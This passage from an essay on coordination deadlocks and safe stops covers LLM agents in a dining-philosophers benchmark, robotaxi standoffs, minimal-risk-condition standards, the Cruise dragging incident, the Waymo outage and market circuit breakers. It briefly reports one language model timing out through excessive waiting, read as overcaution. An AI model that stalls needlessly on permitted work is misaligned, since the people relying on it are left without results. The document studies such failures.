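When the agents acted simultaneously, random agents had the fewest deadlocks, although the difference from GPT-5.2 could be due to chance. Random agents rarely all reach in the same direction, but they also waste many moves, and three of the models got more meals in the same number of steps.

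The deadlock figures also cover more than true deadlocks. A trial counted as deadlocked if at any step the philosophers held all the forks and nobody had two, even though they could still have put one down. It also counted if time ran out before everyone had eaten enough. Most of Claude's failures when acting in turn were timeouts. About 36 per cent of its actions in those trials were waits, compared with 11 per cent for Gemini. This seems closer to excessive caution than to a circular wait. Claude's groups still averaged more meals per step than Gemini's under the same conditions (0.078 against 0.057).

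Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried to prevent deadlocks in the worst case, Gemini 2.5 Flash with all five copies acting at once. The standard instructions already defined deadlock and told the copies to avoid it. The researchers added a paragraph telling even-numbered philosophers to reach right first and odd-numbered ones to reach left first. The deadlock rate fell from 90 per cent to zero in 20 trials, and the groups ate 0.733 meals per step.

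A different paragraph that advised the copies to sometimes wait a turn or two before reaching for a fork also prevented every deadlock, but the groups ate only 0.275 meals per step. Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute the low figure to an asymmetric rule that makes one philosopher eat less, but every copy got the same advice, so the waiting itself seems a likelier cause. Asking the copies to predict their neighbours' moves cut deadlocks to 5 per cent. Identical agents that predict each other perfectly could all decide to wait, so this method probably depended on some randomness in the models' answers.

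Communication helped only when the copies could reply to each other. With one round of simultaneous messages before each move, the deadlock rate was 87 per cent. With three rounds it was zero, although the copies did what they had announced only about three quarters of the time. Each trial with three rounds also needed four to five times as many calls to the model. Without messages, showing the copies their last three or five turns had no detectable effect. Doubling the group to ten cut the rate to 10 per cent, perhaps because ten philosophers are less likely to end up holding one fork each.

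*DPBench* concludes that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines whether a model coordinates. The evidence supports the claim about the protocol better than the claim about capability. Under the same protocol, deadlock rates ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across models, so the choice of model mattered too. For the fixes that involved prompts or several rounds of messages, there are results for only one model, and no deadlocks in 20 trials is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 16 per cent.

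### Buridan's principle

An agent can also take too long to choose when no other agent is involved. In a tale associated with the medieval philosopher Jean Buridan, an ass stands exactly midway between two bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. The tale depends on the ass standing exactly midway, which no real ass does. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport gave a more general argument in *Buridan's Principle*, which he wrote in 1984 and published in 2012.

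Suppose the ass can start anywhere on the line between bale A and bale B, and that if it starts at either bale, it stays there and eats. If a small enough change in the starting point makes only a small change in where the ass is after one minute, then that later position varies without jumps from A to B as the starting point moves from A to B. So at least one starting point leaves the ass between the bales after a minute. The same argument works for any other time limit.

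Lamport's principle is that no device can be guaranteed to make a discrete choice within a fixed time when the choice depends on a continuous input. The principle applies when the physical process is continuous, the range of inputs has no gaps, and some inputs lead to different choices than others.

A default action doesn't avoid the problem. If the rule is "go to A if still undecided after a minute", something has to determine whether the ass is still undecided, which is another discrete choice based on a continuous quantity. A random push doesn't guarantee a decision either, because for any push, some other starting point leaves the ass in between. A digital program can compare two stored numbers in a fixed time, but a sensor first has to turn a continuous signal into those numbers. During that conversion, a circuit can hover between 0 and 1 for longer than it should, a fault engineers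 call metastability.

Long delays are rare in practice. Imagine a ball on a ridge whose distance from the top doubles every tenth of a second. It starts at a random point within half a metre of the top, and the choice is complete once it is half a metre away. After one second, about one ball in a thousand is still within half a metre of the top, and after two seconds, about one in a million. Designers can therefore make failure as unlikely as they want by allowing more time.

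Lamport's examples include a driver who has to judge whether to cross a railway line before a train arrives. The principle matters there because the driver cannot always take more time to decide. It is a poor explanation for two cars that stand still for minutes, since a well-designed controller would very rarely remain undecided that long.

### Agreement when a message may be late

Groups of computers often have to agree on something, such as which of them is in charge. In the consensus problem, each computer starts with a 0 or a 1, they exchange messages, and each eventually decides on 0 or 1. They must all reach the same decision, and both 0 and 1 must be possible outcomes, since otherwise they could always choose 0. If no computer fails, this is easy. Each computer sends its value to all the others, waits for theirs, and chooses the majority value, or 0 in a tie.

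Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision if even one computer may crash without warning. The theorem assumes that messages always arrive but can take any finite time, and that the computers have no clocks for setting a time limit. Under these conditions, the other computers can't tell whether a silent one has crashed or is just slow.

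A state is open if either decision could still follow from it, depending on the order in which messages arrive. The proof first shows that some starting state is open. The starting states can be arranged in a sequence from all 0s to all 1s, with only one computer's value changing at each step. If none were open, the decision would have to change from 0 to 1 between two adjacent states. But if the computer whose value differs between them crashed before sending anything, the others would have the same information in both states and would make the same decision, which is a contradiction.

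The second part shows that an open state can always lead to another open state. The argument applies to any message waiting for delivery. If delivering that message always settled the decision, no matter how many other messages arrived first, there would again be two neighbouring situations with opposite decisions. In one, the message arrives now, and in the other, it arrives just after some other message. If the two messages go to different computers, their order doesn't affect the resulting state. If they go to the same computer, that computer could crash, and the others would be unable to tell the two situations apart. Both cases contradict the claim that the decisions are opposite.

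Repeating this step produces a run in which every message arrives and no computer crashes, yet none of them ever decides. The possibility of a crash is enough to cause this failure, because it means the designer can't make every computer wait for all the others.

Each premise matters. If there is a known limit on how long messages and computations take, the computers can use time limits to tell a crash from a delay. If they can toss coins, they can reach agreement with probability one, as Michael Ben-Or showed in 1983. Lamport's widely used Paxos protocol never lets computers reach different decisions, but it guarantees a decision only while the network behaves well enough.

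The theorem does not apply to two cars on a street, because cars have clocks. A car can wait until neither has moved for ten seconds, then go. But if both cars use the same ten-second limit, they start at the same time, so they still need a way to break the symmetry.

### The freezing robot problem

A robot may also stop because it misjudges how others will respond to it, as Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described in a 2010 paper on moving through crowds. According to Trautman's *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), the freezing robot problem occurs when the surroundings become so complex that the robot's planner classes every way forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes needless evasive moves, although a workable path usually exists.

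Poor forecasts are an obvious possible cause, but sources disagree about their role. The further ahead the robot looks, the less certain it becomes of where each person will be, so the areas it has to avoid spread until they cover the whole floor. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) counts this as one cause, but Trautman and Krause argued that neither the individual forecasts nor their uncertainty has much to do with the problem.

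Suppose a robot 60 centimetres wide meets four people walking side by side down a corridor, with gaps of 40 centimetres between them. The robot knows exactly where each person would walk if the robot weren't there. None of the gaps is wide enough, so it stops. But the people would probably move over to let it through, as they do for each other. The situation is reflexive because the people's paths depend on what the robot does, and a planner that leaves this out of its forecast can't represent the solution. Trautman and Krause propose predicting the robot's path and the people's paths jointly, so that the robot can expect the people to help avoid a collision.

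The remedy depends on people cooperating, and a pedestrian who is looking at a phone may not step aside as the robot expects. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that doesn't rely on cooperation. It predicts where pedestrians will go, identifies the zone in which it could freeze, and steers around that zone. This is more cautious, but it requires free space elsewhere, and the method is meant for moderately dense crowds.

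*Legible and Proactive Robot Planning for Prosocial Human-Robot Interactions* (2024) compares several planners as a robot and a person approach each other head-on. A cautious planner that assumes the person will keep the same velocity makes the robot freeze almost immediately, so the person has to do most of the avoiding. With another planner, both move aside, but the person can't easily read the robot's movement and sways back and forth before passing. The paper's proposed planner makes the robot turn early enough for the person to see which side it is taking.

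A frozen robot is in a deadlock if the people near it politely stop and wait for it to go first, but not if they walk around it.

### Three robotaxis in Austin

According to 610 KONA's *3 Austin Texas Cybercabs “Fight” for Position on Busy Street [VIDEO]*, three driverless taxis, a Waymo, a Zoox and a Tesla Cybercab, blocked each other on a street in Austin, Texas, on 25 October 2026. A Formula 1 race had brought extra taxis onto the roads that weekend. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) describes the incident as the first filmed three-way standoff between robotaxis.

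The accounts agree that the deadlock began on a narrow street with parked cars on both sides, when the Waymo went around the stopped Cybercab and then met the Zoox coming the other way.

The two accounts disagree about what happened next. World Journal's *誰會讓路？* ("Who will give way?") reports that the Zoox gradually reversed until a parked car blocked its way. The Waymo kept closing in, although it seemed to have enough space to pass beside the Zoox. 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a user's post on a Chinese news site, cites the person who filmed the scene and reports that the Cybercab reversed to make way, then moved back and forth without success. In both accounts, the Waymo kept moving forward. World Journal's is more detailed and fits the positions of the cars better, but it too relies on a short video that does not show how the standoff ended.

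None of these accounts quotes Waymo, Zoox or Tesla, so the cause remains unconfirmed. One commenter cited by World Journal guessed that the Waymo had mistaken the front of the Zoox for its back and was following it as if it were traffic ahead. The guess is plausible because a Zoox looks much the same from both ends, but only the Waymo's records could confirm it. The Chinese post blames the standoff on the companies' cars having no way to negotiate with each other. Communication might have helped, but the post offers no evidence that the lack of it caused this standoff.

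Three of Coffman's four conditions for deadlock apply here: two cars can't occupy the same stretch of road, each car keeps its stretch while waiting for the next, and nobody else can easily move them. The fourth, circular wait, was also met if the Waymo and the Zoox each needed the other's stretch. Reversing would have released a stretch, but the parked car prevented that. If the Waymo had room to pass, however, it didn't need the Zoox's stretch, and the cars were stuck because of how the Waymo perceived the scene or planned its path, not because the street forced them into a deadlock.

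Lehmann and Rabin's theorem does not explain the standoff either, because the cars ran different programs, from three companies, and faced different situations. The programs may still have lacked a shared rule for using these differences, such as giving priority to the car that entered the narrow stretch first.

Other encounters in Austin ended differently or had clearer causes. In an earlier one, a Tesla robotaxi and a Waymo met at a narrow gap. Supercar Blondie's *Tesla Robotaxi and Waymo come head-to-head in Texas, see how they react* reports that the Tesla gave way after five minutes, and that many viewers suspected a remote operator had stepped in. Alvarez (2026), in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, describes a standoff that a passenger posted about in early November. According to the passenger, it began when a Waymo turned right into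 the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with his Cybercab. A second Waymo came up behind, so the Cybercab could neither advance nor reverse.

### San Francisco and Miami Beach

Cars from a single company can block each other too. Three Waymos got into a standoff in San Francisco on 6 December 2025 (Hoodline, 2025). According to IBTimes UK's *Waymo Robotaxis Trigger Traffic Jam on San Francisco Street*, Waymo said that two of the cars had bumped slightly while making multi-point turns in a cul-de-sac. They stayed in place with their hazard lights flashing. A third car arrived and stopped, and residents could not get out of their driveways.

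A worker eventually opened the driver's door of the car across the street. The car then backed up by itself, which let another car drive away uphill. Jalopnik's *Waymo Three Way Is Not As Thrilling At It Sounds* also reports that the standoff ended only after a Waymo employee arrived. It is unclear how long the cars blocked the street.

This may not have been a deadlock between the cars. The person who filmed it suspected that a collision protocol kept them still. If so, the third car was waiting for the first two, and those two were waiting for the company's staff, as other Waymos did during the city's power outage later that month. The cars would then not have been waiting for each other in a circle, and better negotiation between them would have made little difference.

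The standoff in Miami Beach ended without visible help. Miami New Times describes a 21-second video of two Waymos standing still at an intersection near Fifth Street and Alton Road, with traffic building up behind one of them, until one of the cars turned right. The date is unclear, and Waymo did not immediately respond to the newspaper's questions. The video doesn't show whether the cars were waiting for each other or the one that turned was only waiting for a gap in the traffic or an instruction from a remote operator. Its turn would have ended the standoff in any of these cases.

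## Stopping as a fallback

A designer who can't guarantee that a machine will always reach a decision can specify what it does when it doesn't. For machines that move, the usual fallback is a safe stop, in which the system moves to a state meant to be harmless and waits there. Like the default of a proof search that finds nothing, a safe stop gives the program a definite output. Unlike a failed proof search, however, a stopped car may be in someone's way.

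### Where a vehicle may stop

Most of the industry takes its vocabulary from *J3016* (2021), a standard from SAE International, an association of automotive engineers. It defines a minimal risk condition as "a stable, stopped condition" to which a driver or an automated system may bring a vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue. This can happen when a part fails or the vehicle leaves the conditions it was designed for.

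J3016 also sorts automated systems into levels. A level 3 system does all the driving in some conditions but can signal a person to take over, and that person has to reach a minimal risk condition if one becomes necessary. A level 4 system, such as a driverless taxi, has to reach that condition without help.

The standard does not specify where the vehicle stops. The vehicle may pull off the road, return to its depot, or stop in its current path. The definition covers only the risk of a crash, so a stop that holds up an ambulance can still satisfy it.

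The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers a narrower case, systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads with no pedestrians or cyclists and a barrier between opposing traffic. It defines a "minimum risk manoeuvre" as the procedure for stopping, not the resulting state. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the system starts the manoeuvre, but it must wait at least ten seconds after the request unless there is a severe failure. It turns on the hazard lights and brakes, normally no harder than 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, a car travelling at 60 km/h stops in about four seconds and 35 metres. The system must choose the stopping place with the lowest risk it can achieve in the circumstances, which may be the hard shoulder or the car's own lane.

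Once the car has stopped, the system switches off, and the car is not allowed to move again without manual input. This rule makes sense when there is a driver in the seat, but a driverless taxi that followed it would stay where it was until someone came to move it.

In 2022, Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, published a proposal to split J3016's definition in two. The attainable condition is the best state the vehicle can reach given everything that has gone wrong, including faults in the automated system. The expected condition is the state that a working automated system should reach in the same vehicle and surroundings. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver could get the car to the shoulder, so stopping in the lane meets both definitions. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the car may be unable to tell whether the way to the shoulder is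 clear. Stopping in the lane is then the best it can do, but the expected condition is still a stop on the shoulder, so the system has failed.

According to the proposal, the definition of level 4 is circular without this distinction. If the minimal risk condition is whatever state a system can reach, then every system that reliably stops counts as level 4. Yet a system that just stops in its lane when the driver doesn't respond has long been the textbook example of level 3. But the proposal requires engineers to separate the automated system from the rest of the vehicle, and it acknowledges that this is hard for parts such as the brake actuators.

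The wording is now changing, though not in this direction. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. The United Nations sent the draft regulation to the countries concerned on 30 July, and it counts as adopted six months later unless more than a fifth of them object (United Nations, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists a proposal from May to replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in an annex. The new term is probably more accurate, since it implies that the risk is reduced rather than minimal.

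GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance on such a condition. The vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. Examples include stopping in a lane as well as on a shoulder or in a parking space. A company would have to report when a vehicle needed to reach the condition but failed to. According to SAE's *ADS* (2026), a paper written for the same negotiations, the text does not require a report when a vehicle reaches the condition in an unsafe place, and the regulation does not define an unsafe place. The international counterpart of J3016, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is also under review.

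### A simple controller behind a complex one

A safe stop is attractive because engineers can often verify it even when they can't verify the rest of the system. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed a general design based on this idea, called Simplex, which Sha described in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*.

A Simplex system has two controllers. The complex one performs well, but nobody has proved that it is safe. The simple one performs less well, but engineers have proved that it can keep the system safe from any state in a set called the recovery region. A decision module lets the complex controller act as long as its next command can't take the system out of the recovery region. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.

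Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second towards an obstacle, and its simple controller only brakes, at 5 metres per second squared. The car then needs 10 metres to stop. The decision module checks the situation every tenth of a second. In that time, the complex controller could increase the car's speed by at most 0.2 metres per second, and the car would cover about one metre. It would then need 10.4 metres to stop. So the module has to hand over to the simple controller if the obstacle is less than about 11.4 metres away.

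The proof needs only the braking formula and one comparison. It holds however the complex controller chooses its commands, and even if the controller never produces one, because the module can treat a missing command like a bad one. Rice's theorem is no obstacle, since nobody has to determine what the complex program would do on every input. But a cautious module interrupts often, and a car that brakes whenever its worst possible next command would be dangerous may be slow in traffic.

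The fallback can be a simpler controller instead of a stop. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one based on the proven control laws of the older 747. An aircraft in flight has no safe stopped state, so the secondary controller has to keep it flying.

The guarantee also depends on its model. The calculation above assumes that the obstacle stays put and the car has measured its distance correctly. If the obstacle is another car that moves forward in response to the first one braking, the recovery region has to be smaller. The model may also leave out what happens after the stop. In the example, a car standing still at a safe distance from the obstacle has met every requirement.

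Stopping is a safe fallback only if the system can stop without causing harm, staying stopped remains harmless while everyone else keeps moving, and someone can end the stop. A train that halts in a burning tunnel leaves its passengers in danger. A lift that halts between floors may be safe, but its passengers need someone to let them out.

### The Cruise pull-over

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked but hit her too, and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 miles per hour, before it stopped again. She survived with severe injuries.

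Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why. The car's software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. It was programmed to get out of traffic after that kind of collision, but here it should have stayed still. One of the car's cameras had the woman's legs in view the whole time, but the software didn't keep track of them. According to the law firm that Cruise also hired, the car could have travelled up to 100 feet. It stopped sooner because it detected that its wheels were turning at different speeds.

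California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, partly because it found the company had not been open about the dragging. In November, Cruise recalled the software of 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision.

The car had already stopped when it caused this further harm. It was trying to move from a bad stopping place to a better one, as the Stanford proposal ordinarily calls for. The proposal makes an exception when the surroundings prevent the move, and a person under the car is clearly such a case, but the exception helps only if the software can recognise that it applies. A Simplex module would have had the same problem, because it compares the measured state with the recovery region, and a person missing from the measured state can't affect the comparison.

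One remedy is a rule that the car stays put after any collision it can't fully account for. That would have prevented the dragging, but it would also leave more cars stopped in traffic, some of them after hitting only a plastic crate.

### San Francisco without power

On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Nearly a third of the city lost power, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each car stops and then takes its turn. Sometimes a car also sends staff a request to confirm that it has chosen the safest option. Staff advise the car but do not drive it, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

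Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so they could often handle one. But the outage also caused a backlog of requests for confirmation, and Waymo accepts that the delays sometimes added to the congestion. Axios describes cars standing at blocked intersections with their hazard lights on while tow-truck operators spent hours removing them. Waymo's account has no figure for how many cars got stuck or for how long, so we can't calculate a failure rate from it.

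A queue like this can grow quickly. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the staff can answer ten requests a minute. If eight arrive each minute, the staff can keep up. If 12 arrive, the backlog grows by two a minute, so after an hour 120 cars are waiting and the next car to ask waits 12 minutes for an answer. The stopped cars also block others, which may then need help. If every second request leads to one more from a blocked car, eight original requests a minute become 16.

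Cars normally run into trouble at different times, so a small staff can look after a large fleet. When the traffic lights fail across the city, they all run into the same trouble at once. A brief stop does little harm when one car in a thousand makes it, but it can block a junction when several cars stop there together. Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, when it presumably had far fewer cars than the roughly 1,000 that Axios counted in San Francisco by the time of the outage.

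The law professor Bryant Walker Smith had argued for four years that the minimal risk condition should define the least acceptable kind of stop, and in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* he argued that the episode showed why. In his view, a car that waits for advice by pausing in an active lane, where a human driver would not pause, is arguably a level 3 system because it relies on a person to get to safety.

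Smith also listed possible causes, which he called speculation. The outage might have cut the cars' connection to the staff, as the experts Axios consulted suspected. The cars might have received advice and rejected it because nothing the staff suggested met the cars' own safety conditions. Or the company might have managed the queue badly. Waymo's later account supports an explanation based on the queue, although Waymo didn't say whether some cars also lost their connection.

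Some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Smith points out that staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately. If the system takes requests in order of arrival, staff may clear a car to go while the car in front of it is still waiting. The cleared car still can't move, so staff have spent time on it without easing the blockage.

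Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in groups. The cars were able to pull over once told to, which suggests that many of them could have reached a better stopping place earlier. Waymo has since begun giving the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This should shorten the queue, since a car that can attribute a dark signal to an outage has less need to request help.

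### Stopped cars and emergency crews

A stopped car is least likely to be harmless when it is in the way of a fire engine or ambulance. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had recorded more than 50 cases that year in which driverless cars interfered with its work. In one report, it blamed two stopped Cruise cars for delaying an ambulance. Cruise disputed this, saying the ambulance had room to pass.

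During the 2025 outage, the city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, called Waymo's chief executive to get its cars off the road after hearing that they were blocking emergency vehicles. Axios reports that the company complied and that Lurie asked for a direct line for such events. The call ended the stop, but no city could rely on one in an earthquake, when phones may be down and every robotaxi company may have the same problem.

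A California law passed in 2024 and effective from July 2026 sets up a more regular procedure. Emergency officials can send a company a message that marks out an area, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. This lets the people whom the stopped cars are obstructing end the stop. However, a car can't obey if it has lost its connection or if other stopped cars are blocking it.

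The AVSC (2025), a consortium of companies working on automated vehicles, published a taxonomy of the conditions in which a driverless vehicle may be standing still. In August 2026, the AVSC (2026) published guidance on training remote assistants, which covers qualifications, interfaces and the assistants' well-being. Better training should make each answer faster and more reliable, but it would not have been enough in December 2025 if requests arrived several times faster than a well-trained staff could answer them. Smith wants companies and cities to plan together for such days, including the possibility that remote assistants and retrieval crews will have more work than they can handle.

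### A five-second pause

Stock exchanges also use stopping as a fallback. When prices fall very fast, an exchange may halt trading to give people time to think. Here the people affected know the rule in advance, so they can act before it applies.

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and largely recovered within about half an hour. The federal market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published a joint report on it that September. Much of the early selling was in E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. One large investor had started a program to sell 75,000 of them, worth about $4.1 billion. It sold at a pace of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

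Volume was a poor sign of how many people wanted to buy. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. They were mostly passing the same contracts to each other, which raised the volume and made the selling program sell faster.

At 2:45:28 p.m., the exchange's computers paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The pause was an automatic safeguard against a cascade of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can lower the price enough to set off the next. During the pause, selling pressure partly eased and more buyers appeared. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

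The timing makes it plausible that the pause helped, but nobody can know what the price would have done without it. Buyers might have returned anyway at such low prices. The pause didn't cover trading in individual shares, where the worst trades came afterwards. Some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000, because the only offers left were placeholders that nobody had expected to be used.

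Those gaps had much to do with another kind of stop. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too far, so that people could check for errors. This was a sensible safe stop for each firm, but when many firms paused at once, their offers to buy disappeared while others kept selling, and prices fell further. The five-second pause in the futures market didn't have this effect because it stopped sellers too.

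### China's circuit breakers

On 1 January 2016, China introduced circuit breakers, rules that halt a whole market when an index falls or rises by a set amount. A 5 per cent move in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move would close the market for the rest of the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index fell 5 per cent by early afternoon, and trading stopped for 15 minutes. About six minutes after it resumed, the index was down 7 per cent and the market closed. On 7 January, the index fell 5 per cent within a quarter of an hour of the opening. It reached 7 per cent a minute or two after the halt ended, so the day had less than 15 minutes of trading. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. Its spokesman said the circuit breaker was not the main cause of the fall but had produced a "magnet effect",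 in which prices are drawn towards the level that triggers a halt.

For example, suppose an investor may need her money soon. She can sell now for 94, or wait until later in the day and get 95 on average if the market is still open. If it closes first, being stuck costs her 10. If the probability that it closes is h, waiting is worth 95 − 10h, so she should sell now if h is above 0.1.

The probability h depends on what other investors do, because early selling pushes the index towards the threshold. Suppose h is 0.02 if few of them sell early and 0.6 if most of them do. If she expects few early sales, waiting is worth 94.8 and she waits. If she expects many, waiting is worth 89 and she sells. When everyone reasons this way, both expectations come true, and the market has two fixed points. Without the rule, h would be zero and she would have no reason to hurry. (The example leaves out the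 falling price itself, which can also make people rush to sell.)

The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam made a version of this argument in 1994. In his model, traders who fear being locked in bring their trades forward, which can make prices more variable and a halt more likely. More recently, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, modelled a market of optimists and pessimists in which the optimists borrow to hold more shares. Because optimists can't sell during a halt, they sell when one looks likely, and the price then depends more on the pessimists. The halt rule narrows the day's price range, but makes prices more volatile near the threshold and more likely to reach it.

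There is also a good theoretical case for halts. Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein argued in 1991 that buyers may stay away from a falling market because they don't know what price they will pay when their orders go through. A halt lets the exchange collect orders and publish information about them, so buyers know what they are committing to. This argument fits what happened in the E-mini better than the magnet argument does, though only computers and very alert people could react within the five-second halt.

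### Evidence for the magnet

Price limits on individual shares provide more data than rare market-wide halts. A 2003 study of the Taiwan Stock Exchange, by David Cho, Jeffrey Russell, George Tiao and Ruey Tsay, found that prices sped up as they approached the upper daily limit. The evidence for the lower limit was weak, which fits poorly with an explanation based on panic selling. David Abad and Roberto Pascual (2007) found no such "magnet effect" on the Spanish exchange. There, a share that reached its limit went into an auction of about five minutes, so nobody risked being locked in for long.

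Halts of whole markets point the same way, although there are few of them.

| Market | First halt | Next threshold | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 27 October 1997 | 30 minutes, after a fall of about 4.5% | About 7%, which closed the market that day | Reached about 25 minutes after reopening |
| China, 4 and 7 January 2016 | 15 minutes, after a fall of 5% | 7%, closing the market for the day | Reached within minutes on both days |
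| United States, four days in March 2020 | 15 minutes, after a fall of 7% | 13%, for another 15 minutes | Never reached |

In 1997 and 2016, investors who came back from the first halt knew that a further fall of two or three percentage points would stop trading until the next day. In March 2020, the next threshold was six points away and would have stopped trading for another 15 minutes. But a market already falling fast will often fall two more points and seldom six, whatever the rules are, so the table doesn't prove that fear of the next halt explains the difference.

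The speed of the fall is more informative. On 4 January 2016, the market took more than two hours of trading to fall the first 5 per cent. At that pace, the next 2 per cent would have taken most of an hour, but it took about six minutes. The magnet effect would explain this, but so would 15 minutes' worth of sell orders arriving at once when the market reopened.

Investors in China also had other reasons to sell. The currency was falling, manufacturing data were weak, and a ban on share sales by large investors was about to expire. After the regulator suspended the circuit breakers, the CSI 300 still fell about 5 per cent on 11 January and about 6 per cent on 26 January, so the rule didn't create the pressure to sell. But on both days the index reached or passed the old first threshold without falling 7 per cent, which is at least consistent with the rule having made things worse.

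### When waiting helps

When others know an agent's rule for stopping, they can respond to it, so stopping doesn't take the agent out of a reflexive situation. On the one-lane street, a car known to wait whenever it is in doubt works well with a bolder car, but two cautious cars deadlock. A company that tests one cautious car among human drivers may therefore get good results that don't carry over to a street full of copies of that car.

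People who know the rule can also take advantage of it. The urban planner Adam Millard-Ball argued in 2018 that pedestrians will step into the road more freely once they know that automated cars always stop for them. In July 2023, protesters in San Francisco found that they could disable a robotaxi without any technical skill by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. The car stopped because its software could not interpret the cone, and it stayed there until someone took the cone away.

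Stopping is useful when something that bears on the decision can change during the wait. In the futures market, new buyers could arrive. A Waymo at a dark traffic signal was waiting for an answer from a person, which is reasonable if the answer takes a few seconds but not if it takes ten minutes while the car sits in the middle of a junction.

The wait also has to do less harm than the mistake it prevents, and people must not gain much by acting before it begins. Short halts help because an investor who expects to be locked in for only five minutes has little reason to sell in a hurry. In the Spanish auctions, the exchange also ended the halt at a random moment in the 30 seconds after the five minutes were up, so that nobody could profit by placing an order at the last instant. Holmes used the same remedy against Moriarty. It changes the timing of the halt but doesn't remove investors' reasons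 for selling.

Extra time doesn't help players choose among several equilibria if their options and information stay the same. However long the two cautious cars wait on the one-lane street, there is still no reason for either to go first. Someone would have to use the time to create a reason, for instance by getting out and waving one of the cars through.

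## How people change the framework

An agent poses its decision problem within a framework, meaning the options, descriptions, goals and rules it works with. If two drivers are blocking each other and one gets out to wave the other through, the original problem still has no answer, but both drivers now face a different problem. People can change their framework in at least three ways. They can redescribe the options. Two drivers who see only "go" and "wait" have no reason to choose differently from each other, but if both notice an empty driveway beside one of the cars, it is fairly clear which car should pull in. They can also change whose goal they pursue, by asking what would be best for the two of them together. Or they can change the rules, as a town does when it makes the street one-way.

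### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people in New Haven, Connecticut, where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City if the two had not agreed on a place or time. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. A payoff table for this game would show a huge number of equally good equilibria. The booth stands out because of what people know about it, which the table does not include.

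Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, tested whether people look for such answers on purpose or just give whatever comes to mind. They put the same questions to two groups of students. The 88 people in one group could answer however they liked. The 90 in the other tried to give the same answer as an unknown partner and earned money for matching. These were the most common answers to five of the questions:

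| Question | Free to answer anything | Trying to match |
|---|---|---|
| Any day of the year | 25 December, 6% | 25 December, 44% |
| A boy's name | John, 9% | John, 50% |
| A colour | Blue, 39% | Red, 59% |
| A positive number | 7, 11% | 1, 40% |
| Heads or tails | Heads, 76% | Heads, 87% |

Two people drawn at random from the matching group would agree on heads or tails about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent in the other group. A pair from the matching group would agree on the number only about one time in five, though that is still far better than chance.

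The switch from 7 to 1 is the most interesting result. Someone who only guessed what other people like would have said 7. The students who chose 1 seem to have looked for a rule that picks out a single answer and that a partner would also find, such as "the smallest".

Focal points can also work when the players' interests conflict. Schelling asked people to imagine that A gets $3 and B gets $2 if both say heads, and the reverse if both say tails. This is the Battle of the Sexes with different labels, and the payoffs alone don't settle what either player should choose. Of 22 people in each role, 16 As and 15 Bs said heads, so most of the Bs settled for the smaller share. Paired at random, they would have matched 58 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent at the mixed equilibrium. No money was at stake, but in paid experiments published in 2008, Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval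 Rottenstreich found that even a tiny difference between the players' shares could undo much of the coordination that labels had produced.

### What the players notice

The economist Michael Bacharach turned Schelling's observation into a theory. *The Variable Frame Theory of Focal Points* (Bacharach and Bernasconi, 1997) defines a player's frame as the set of attributes the player thinks about when looking at the options. The players choose rationally, but the game they play depends on which attributes they happen to notice.

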